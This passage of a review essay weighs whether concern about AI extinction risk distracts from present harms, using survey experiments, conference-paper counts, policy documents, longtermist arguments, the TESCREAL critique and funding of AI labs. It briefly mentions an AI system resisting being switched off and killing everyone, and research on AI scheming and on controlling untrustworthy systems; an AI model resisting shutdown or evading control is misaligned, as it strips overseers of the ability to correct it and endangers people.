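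To show that existential risk "takes" resources from present harms, a critic has to compare what present harms received with what they would have received otherwise. This comparison is the hardest to make, because nobody can observe a world in which the open letters of 2023 never appeared. Most of the available evidence is about amounts or shares, and either can mislead. If AI as a whole is growing fast, work on present harms could receive more each year and still get less than it would have without the attention to existential risk. Its share could also fall without anyone losing a grant, although a smaller share can still matter to people who want to be the ones governments consult.

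The first systematic look at the data came at the end of 2023, from someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. It mostly measured amounts, using five kinds of evidence: policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it for their conclusion that worries about distraction may be overstated.

The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the months after the letters. But at the British summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

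Google searches for well-known critics and for AI ethics organisations held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model accounts for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, but some of those followers may have been interested in the dispute over extinction risk and not in present harms such as wrongful arrests.

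The grants are more persuasive evidence because they are less likely to reflect mere curiosity. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 to over $440,000 a year over the same period. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's current harms. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the August 2023 decisions may have come before the letters had any influence.

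The comparison with environmentalism is the least useful of the five. Supporters of AI safety often point out that campaigners against overfishing don't accuse climate scientists of distracting people. Perhaps some environmental campaigners would be right to make that accusation, since air pollution contributes to around a tenth of all deaths and gets much less attention than the climate. The example shows that one good cause can draw attention away from another, but it isn't evidence about whether this has happened in AI.

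Only the search model was designed to estimate an effect, and its assumptions were too strong for the result to be more than weak evidence. The rest of the evidence makes a collapse in support for AI ethics in 2023 very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that AI ethics would have grown faster if the public had never heard of extinction risk.

### Survey experiments on public concern

An experiment can show what would otherwise have happened, at least for individual opinion, because researchers can randomly assign who reads about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between Americans and Britons. The two political scientists published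 their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, these were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. (Only the third experiment asked all three questions.)

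The headlines about extinction raised participants' estimate of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, their estimate of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. If the distraction argument held at this level, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough that a few results would look strong by luck. After they adjusted for this, the third experiment's smaller rise of 0.12 points in the estimate for immediate harms could have been chance.

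One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. That is a weak reason to dismiss the result, since a p-value of 0.049 would have been nearly the same evidence. A better reason to doubt it is that Hoes and Gilardi tried to reproduce it in a third experiment, with 4,800 participants, and found an effect of +0.11. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% interval between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, although a very small one remains possible.

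Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Campaigners have found something similar. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations and a communications agency, reviewed why warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and tested messages on 1,063 people. Concern about AI rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Warnings about extinction that failed to move people are unlikely to have displaced their concern about these subjects.

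But participants in the experiments rated each risk on its own scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. This is an important limit, because the experiments didn't test what happens when people have to choose between risks, as a minister does who has room for only one AI bill this year. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes herself was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A commentator on the safety side was less careful, writing in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true", although she had checked only one version of it.

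The critics' best reply is that the distraction occurs in how funders spend their money, which experts governments consult and what regulators find time for. Settling whether this happens requires evidence about those institutions, which survey experiments can't provide.

### What happened to ethics research at AI conferences

Conference papers are one source of evidence, because they reflect what researchers, funders and reviewers consider worth doing. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences were mainstream venues for machine learning or language processing, and three, including FAccT and AIES, focused on ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability, and everything else. A second pass removed papers in which ethics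 or safety was only a minor topic.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 |

Ethics papers rose as a share of all conference papers. If they had only kept pace with the conferences, there would have been about 920 in 2025, but there were nearly 300 more. Safety papers increased even faster, so among papers on either subject, the share on ethics fell from 90% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Both sides can therefore cite an accurate figure from the same table, but neither figure shows how many ethics papers there would have been without the growth in safety research.

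A conference that triples in size has room for both subjects, so safety papers are unlikely to have displaced ethics papers one for one. Displacement could still occur earlier, when a doctoral student picks a topic or a company decides whom to hire. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, just after chatbots came into wide use and the open letters appeared. The chatbots gave researchers new systems to study, and the letters may have motivated some of them, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

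The critics care most about the mainstream conferences, because most AI researchers publish there. Ethics had a 4.2% share at these conferences in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. Silva and Oduro write that ethics "fell" to 4.2%, but they don't give the starting value, and a fall since 2020 is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. FAccT and AIES published 138 papers in 2020. The mainstream share could have started above 4.2% only if fewer than 30 of those papers counted as ethics, which would be strange for two ethics conferences. If the proportion that counted was about the same in 2020 as over the whole period, the mainstream share that year was around 3%. It may have peaked between 2020 and 2025 and then declined, or Silva and Oduro may mean that the share is lower when the ethics conferences are excluded.

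These results depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, because AI companies' own safety policies use it. They put general work on making systems reliable in a separate class. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier sorted many of the same papers with a broader definition, and the two classifications agree well on ethics but badly on safety. Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 papers as safety, and Silva and Oduro classed only 27% of those the same way. With the broader definition, and with explainability included as Roytburg and Miller do, safety and ethics were already about equal over the whole period (2,226 papers to 2,091 among those in both data sets). So safety may not have started from almost nothing in 2020, and the claim that it overtook ethics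 in 2025 holds under the narrow definition. The margin in 2025 was also only 69 papers, which could easily be due to errors in deciding which papers treat their subject as more than a side note, the least reliable step in the process.

Most of these safety papers are not directly about extinction either. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attempts to provoke bad behaviour from models, and alignment training make up 72% of them. Biological weapons, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods of controlling an untrustworthy system account for 28 of 2,182 papers. Somebody might work on interpretability because they fear human extinction or because they want to know why a chatbot makes mistakes, so the growth of this research is a poor measure of attention to extinction.

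Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The gap is real, but two of their rules widen it. They normally classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics, which removed from safety many of the papers most likely to mention affected groups. They also did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, even though a catastrophe would harm a great many people. Still, the safety figure hardly changed while the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold, so the field's growth did not come with a greater focus on present harms.

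The results on race depend less on how the papers were classified. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Some researchers have found that filters for abusive text discriminate against speakers of African American English. These filters are a safety measure, but their papers describe the problem as one of ethics. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, at about the same rate as ethics research in general. Silva and Oduro interpret the pattern through the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's work on who counts as human, and they accept Gebru and Torres's claim that AI safety has roots in eugenics. One can accept the counts without accepting that interpretation or that claim.

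These findings support a complaint about exclusion. Research on racism in AI kept growing, but outside the AI safety literature, so a company that read only safety papers would learn almost nothing about it.

### Institutions, laws and money

Being left out of a research field matters more if governments and companies let that field decide what they test for. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how present harms could be neglected in this way. If "safety" means preventing catastrophes from future systems, people who set priorities for safety research will rank projects on present harms lower, and officials who want advice on safety will have no reason to call experts on discrimination, even if nobody has decided that discrimination is unimportant. As Bo and colleagues note, safety researchers have responded to such criticism by taking up governance and the study of how whole systems fail,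 so the narrow meaning isn't used everywhere.

Catastrophic risks largely take priority over present harms in AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. According to Silva and Oduro, these usually cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most, with the exception of NVIDIA's and Cohere's, contain no threshold for discrimination, so a model that treated Black users worse in housing decisions would not trigger any safeguard. Companies created the frameworks to deal with catastrophes, so discrimination was not displaced from them. But a 2025 New York law requires developers of the most advanced models to have frameworks, which makes a company's choice of what to include more than a private matter. Regulators may also have only enough staff to check what the frameworks cover.

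The picture is less alarming in US federal documents. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 proposed and enacted documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than environmental and socioeconomic risks. In a related analysis of about 1,000 documents, MIT researchers found that the five most common subjects included privacy and transparency, both long-standing concerns of AI ethics, but not loss of control. Environmental harm, which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors raised near the start of "Stochastic Parrots", was among the least common subjects, along with concentration of power.

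This evidence has limits. MIT's *AI Governance Map* consists mostly of proposals from American government bodies, and many proposals never become law. Most of the documents in Hung and colleagues' study that mention a risk give it a few sentences at most. Existing laws against discrimination may also protect people without mentioning AI, and the collection would not include those laws. Both analyses also pool several years. A test for displacement would need to compare how much documents from 2021 and from 2024 or 2025 say about discrimination, and work out how much of any change came from a new president's priorities. A ranking of subjects over six years can't do that, but it does make it hard to believe that extinction risk has come to dominate federal policy.

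Displacement is most plausible where the number of places is fixed. If a summit has four roundtables on risk and one covers loss of control, three are left for other risks. The British organisers said in 2023 that they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits don't usually discuss local air pollution either. This is a fair defence of one event, but it is less convincing for bias than for local pollution, because companies sell the same models worldwide. It also works only if those other processes and governments actually deal with the harms.

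Politicians can resist such pressure. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions a House of Lords report that called fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords gave cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as examples of those issues. They did not include racial discrimination, so a government could act on the distraction argument and still neglect much of what AI ethics researchers study.

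Money is the hardest part to judge. The grant figures above stop in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a comparable series for 2025 or 2026. Even a complete list of grants would not show what AI ethics has lost, because that depends on where the money for AI safety would otherwise have gone, which varies by funder. Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism supported several causes before AI safety became a large one. Without it they would probably have spent more on global health or preventing pandemics, and not much on audits of facial recognition. A government research agency, however, may well pay for a new safety programme out of the same budget that supports work on fairness.

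## What do the critics object to in longtermism?

Some critics object to how longtermism ranks present harms, and would reject it even if it had never taken money from projects that address them. If enough people might live in the future, almost anything that happens to people today can look minor compared with a small change in the risk of extinction. Critics also object to where the view came from and to the people who promote it.

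### The expected-value argument

Longtermists often start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years.

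Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on this. He supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸, then saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, or 100 million. "In expectation" means on average. The action will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people.

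This was Bostrom's most cautious estimate. If future minds can run on computers, he thought there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he calculated, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (By his own figures the result should be ten billion times larger still.)

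The longtermist argument depends on premises that people can reject. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list the main ones: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. They add that not all longtermists accept these claims. The third is probably the most controversial. Many people think it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make additional happy people. On that view, extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the 10¹⁶ people who never came to exist would not add to the loss.

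In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener challenges the assumption that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He argues that doing so would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. But he also thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now, so his argument is mainly a problem for the strongest forms of longtermism.

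Bostrom assumed his moral premises to keep the case simple, without trying to prove them, and said they could be relaxed. He called his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral ends.

The sum also has an empirical weakness. In a series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One reason to suspect this is that the 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity survives for the full billion years. Bostrom himself called estimates of 10–20% existential risk this century fairly typical. If the risk were 20% in every century, a humanity that survived this one could expect to last about five centuries in total, or five billion lives at a billion per century. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 50 lives in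 expectation, instead of 100 million.

Longtermists usually reply that the danger is concentrated in the near future and will then fall. They may be right, but the argument works only if the present is dangerous and the far future is extraordinarily safe.

### Can large numbers make present injustice negligible?

Torres presented Bostrom's reasoning as a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Torres wrote that Bostrom would obviously press the second. Bostrom had come close to saying this when he wrote that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion lives. On his cautious estimate, reducing the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is worth as much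 as saving those lives. A wrongful arrest is negligible by comparison, which helps explain why people who study wrongful arrests find the reasoning alarming.

Torres also worries about what people might do to protect such a valuable future, and asks "what exactly is off the table" if the end is paradise and can justify the means. The philosopher Alice Crary takes up this worry in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023). She grants that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures, but thinks even those who oppose such measures have few safeguards against them.

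Crary objects mainly to how longtermists judge outcomes, and her objection would remain if the numbers were much smaller. Like other effective altruists, longtermists try to take a detached point of view and add up people's well-being. She thinks this method can't detect systematic injustice, because understanding what is wrong with the treatment of an oppressed group requires knowing the history of the institutions responsible. She therefore wants philosophers to stop asking whether additional happy people make the world better, a question she doesn't think makes sense in the abstract.

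Crary's main example is climate change. In their books, MacAskill and Ord ask whether warming could cause human extinction, and both rate it a smaller risk than AI and engineered pathogens. MacAskill's "best guess" is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. Crary finds this chilling, because climate change is already killing and displacing people, many of them from Indigenous and other long-mistreated groups. She also complains that MacAskill and Ord consider only remedies that fit the existing economic system, which suits the billionaires who fund their movement.

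Crary is right that a calculation can leave out whatever its author did not think to measure. But some choices require comparing very different goods. A health minister dividing a budget between malaria and pandemic preparation needs some way to weigh them, and knowing why malaria mostly affects the poor answers only part of the question.

One reply to the charge that longtermists would sacrifice the present is MacAskill's distinction between longtermism and strong longtermism. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he wrote that he preferred to promote the weaker view because he was more confident in it. He added that the two views recommend the same actions most of the time, given how little anyone currently does for the long term. Crary says her argument applies to both, and points out that MacAskill has defended the strong version in academic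 work. His comment partly supports her, because if both views usually lead to the same actions, the distinction is reassuring only about extreme cases, though these are the cases that worry Torres most.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Brennan replies that Torres confuses thought experiments with plans. Moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases to find out where a principle fails. Longtermist philosophers generally treat it as a paradox that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can seem to justify certain deaths, and many are trying to resolve it. Brennan also notes that funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for people alive today as well as work on the long-term future.

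This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists are acting on the worst implications of their arguments, and Brennan thinks Torres has produced little evidence that they are. It is a weaker answer to Crary's complaint about safeguards. Effective altruists speak of getting off the "crazy train" when an argument leads to a monstrous conclusion, but Brennan admits that they struggle to say what principle they use to decide when to get off. They therefore rely mostly on their own good sense to protect the present.

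The argument became personal in an earlier exchange. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote that Torres had misrepresented longtermism. Torres reprinted her whole essay with corrections inserted and accused her of a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. Balwit did have a conflict of interest, but that isn't evidence of which of them understood Bostrom better.

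Shulman and Thornley, who want longtermists to succeed, concede more than Brennan does. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and pay for them by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive now miss out on cures. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to set policy. So Torres is right that the argument has conclusions most people would find unacceptable, but wrong to suppose that longtermists in general accept them.

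### TESCREAL and the link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres also make a claim about history. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for that website. It stands for seven ideologies:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create new kinds of minds.
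- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: Brennan calls this a near-synonym for extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They claim that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

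The clearest historical link is Julian Huxley, a biologist and a president of the British Eugenics Society, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, dates the movement itself to the late 1980s. Earlier eugenicists had tried to control who had children, often by force, while modern transhumanists mostly want individuals to be free to enhance themselves. Gebru and Torres nonetheless regard the later movement as a second wave of eugenics. There are personal links as well. Bostrom is a transhumanist, and in January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in the mid-1990s. (Crary thinks the apology was racist too.)

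A view can be right even if it grew out of an objectionable one. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and statisticians are right to keep using both. The history is relevant if the new view still relies to some extent on what was objectionable in the old one.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks human enhancement expresses contempt for disabled people can therefore object to what he means by existential risk, whatever the concept's origins. But this objection doesn't apply to the argument that a very capable AI system might resist being switched off and kill everyone, because that argument doesn't assume that some human beings are superior to others.

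Crary mentions another example, which concerns people's effects on the future rather than heredity. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. He later added a note denying that he considered these lives intrinsically more valuable, and saying that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary objects that Beckstead has not renounced the reasoning. The example shows how a theory that counts everyone equally can still favour the rich if it values a life partly for its contribution to the far future.

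Gebru and Torres's claim that the seven ideologies belong together is harder to assess. Brennan thinks the label has some value, because people in Silicon Valley often share assumptions that outsiders don't notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Yet both expect AI to transform the world and intelligent life from Earth to spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

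But Brennan accuses Torres of writing as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist might fear advanced AI without being a transhumanist, or might only want to buy malaria nets. Globaia's guide is more careful, noting that people associated with these ideologies don't all hold every view and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to them. This qualification makes the thesis easier to defend but the acronym less useful for judging any particular person. Showing that cosmism influenced an AI company's decisions would require evidence about that company.

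The grouping also puts some allies on opposite sides. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important practical question about AGI.

### Who speaks for humanity?

Critics also object that a few unrepresentative people are acting as self-appointed spokespeople for humanity. Crary describes longtermism as "the brainchild of a group of white men at an elite university", though she says her objections are not fundamentally about this, and she gives no figures for the make-up of the wider movement. Cremer and Kemp made a related criticism in 2021, asking whose idea of a good future the study of existential risk relied on.

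The objection is more serious because effective altruism has so much money. One of the movement's leaders estimated in 2021 that donors had pledged $46 billion to it, and MacAskill put the figure at $30 billion in May 2022. Before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund had committed about $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Crary argues that large charities can decide what counts as good without answering to anyone. They also pay little tax, which leaves less public money for voters to decide how to spend.

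These facts do not show that longtermists are mistaken about extinction. If the danger is real, it will kill people who were never consulted, no matter who noticed it first. The complaint about charities also applies to the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which helped to fund Gebru's institute. Crary seems willing to accept this, since she approvingly cites a long debate about the political influence of foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller. But the make-up of the group matters more when its members move from warning of a danger to deciding what "humanity's potential" consists of, because they would need to consult the people affected before making that decision, though not before warning them.

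Shulman and Thornley propose a democratic limit on longtermism in politics, under which longtermists would ask governments to spend only what citizens would be willing to pay to protect themselves and to honour their moral commitments. Anyone who wanted more would first have to persuade the public. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the far future, their government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

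Shulman and Thornley are hopeful that people can be persuaded. They cite a survey that asked whether extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity narrowly survived. Only 23% of respondents thought so at first. The share was 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that most people don't start with Parfit's view but many could come to share it.

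Their proposal would answer much of the objection if longtermists stuck to it, but nothing obliges them to. It also covers only what governments do. A billionaire can fund research on the far future without asking anyone, and a cost-benefit test based on what Americans will pay gives people in poorer countries no say.

### The case for AI safety without longtermism

These objections would matter little to AI safety if the case for it did not depend on longtermism. In April 2022, four months before *What We Owe the Future* came out, Alexander argued that the case could be made without it. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If that was roughly right and you were under about 50, he wrote, AI that did not share human goals might kill "you and everyone you know". He saw no reason to begin by asking people to care about their descendants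 in the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*.

Alexander could think of cases in which the two outlooks would disagree. In one, a donor can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or gain a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also wipe out all future generations. But Alexander had to invent the option of ending poverty for a billion people to make the two choices equal, and he doubted that such choices arise in practice.

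Counting only the living also removes the enormous numbers that worry Torres. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million in his own calculation. Nobody could use a figure as small as 80 to justify an atrocity. The smaller numbers also mean that work on preventing extinction can be worthwhile on this basis only if the risk is substantial and people can reduce it.

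Shulman and Thornley make the fullest attempt to show that both conditions hold. They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world's population will stay below 9 billion for the next decade, these figures give an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

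Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. If these reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value of a life that the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting future benefits at 7% a year, the highest official rate, lowers the total to $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even without counting future generations or foreigners. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

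Most of the money in this example would go on pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so the total doesn't show whether the AI part is worth funding. But if reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion, a reduction of about 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000, would justify spending $10 billion. On Ord's estimate, AI poses a risk of about 1% over the decade, so the spending would have to remove about a five-hundredth of that risk.

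The result depends almost entirely on that 1%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley themselves call the estimates for AI their most speculative. For a critic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at one in a million, even eliminating the risk would not be worth $10 billion. Brennan thinks Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is also about how likely each danger is, since Torres worries more than they do about climate change and less about AI.

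AI safety can be worth some money without being the top priority. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubted that existential risk would come first for someone who gave no weight to future generations. One commenter on his post agreed, suggesting that to put it first, people would have to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. In the commenter's view, the first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk might be very cost-effective, but later spending would achieve less, and someone who cared only about the present could reasonably prefer to buy malaria nets. The commenter added that valuing future generations this much still fell well short of strong longtermism, because ordinary morality gives them some weight too.

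MacAskill had other reasons for keeping longtermism in the argument. He agreed that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that removing the philosophy would win over the critics, since many people online already dismissed AI risk as a "tech bro issue" or a doomsday cult. He also feared that people who care only about those alive today might come to want faster AI. Someone who thinks AI could give them an immensely long and happy life may accept a small risk of extinction to get it, especially if they expect to die before a more cautious world built it.

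## Does AI safety work help the companies that build AI?

MacAskill feared that making the case for AI safety without longtermism could lead people to want faster AI. In her Wired essay, Gebru blamed his movement's money and ideas for a race in AI that was already under way. After the open letters of 2023, critics often made the related charge that warnings about extinction work as advertising for AI companies.

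The funding links behind Gebru's charge are mostly real, but it is much harder to tell how much they sped up AI. Companies do benefit in some of the ways described in the advertising charge, but a company can also benefit from a true warning.

### Gebru's argument

Gebru began with the beliefs of effective altruists, many of whom had concluded that preventing an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. According to Gebru, effective altruists also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they aimed to make it good for humanity. She compared this to building a benevolent god instead of a devil.

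She did not explain why people who fear AGI would fund companies working towards it, but others have. One reason is that some dangers may appear only in large models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, said when it announced a funding round in 2022 that its research on sudden changes in the performance of such models showed "the need for studying safety issues at scale". By this reasoning, someone has to build a large model before anyone can make one safe. The other reason is competition. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes a CNN reporter's summary of this argument, which is that if AI could be catastrophic, it is important for the "good guys" to control it.

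Gebru's main example was OpenAI. Musk, Thiel and others founded it in 2015 with a commitment of $1 billion and a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Five years later it released GPT-3, a large language model, which Gebru believes set off the race to build ever larger models that "Stochastic Parrots" criticised. She thought the results were plain by late 2022. Meta had just withdrawn its public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, because researchers had got it to write papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, called restrictions like OpenAI's "paternalistic", and OpenAI then dropped its limits on sharing realistic generated faces on social media.

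The last part of Gebru's argument is about research. Effective altruists paid for student groups and university courses on AI safety. A workshop planned for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, with sponsorship from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Gebru had never seen prizes that large in any academic field. She wanted to see more work like that of Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori under a licence that makes sure Māori people benefit first from their data.

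Gebru's argument is weakest in linking effective altruism to the race. She does not connect Meta or Stability AI with the movement, and Stability AI competed by rejecting safety measures. Her examples are good evidence that companies were racing and that the race did harm, but they also suggest that a company doesn't need to fear AGI to join in. Google was already building language models before GPT-3. Holding effective altruists responsible assumes that the race would have started later or gone more slowly without them.

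The essay got little factual scrutiny when somebody reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The poster suggested a database of "misinformation" about the movement in major news outlets but named no error in Gebru's essay. One person replied that rebutting such articles would waste effective altruists' time. Another disputed what they took to be her inference that safety research must serve AI investors' financial interests because they had paid for it. (This commenter also thought that Gebru's concerns about present harms deserved work, and would not have missed large language models if companies had withdrawn them from the public.) The objection partly misses her point, which was that rich people pay for research that fits their beliefs, and this can distort a field even if none of them profits.

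### Who paid for OpenAI and Anthropic?

Gebru's evidence that effective altruists were behind OpenAI is weak. Musk and Thiel had spoken at the movement's conferences, and Musk had called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. But many people speak at conferences of movements they don't belong to.

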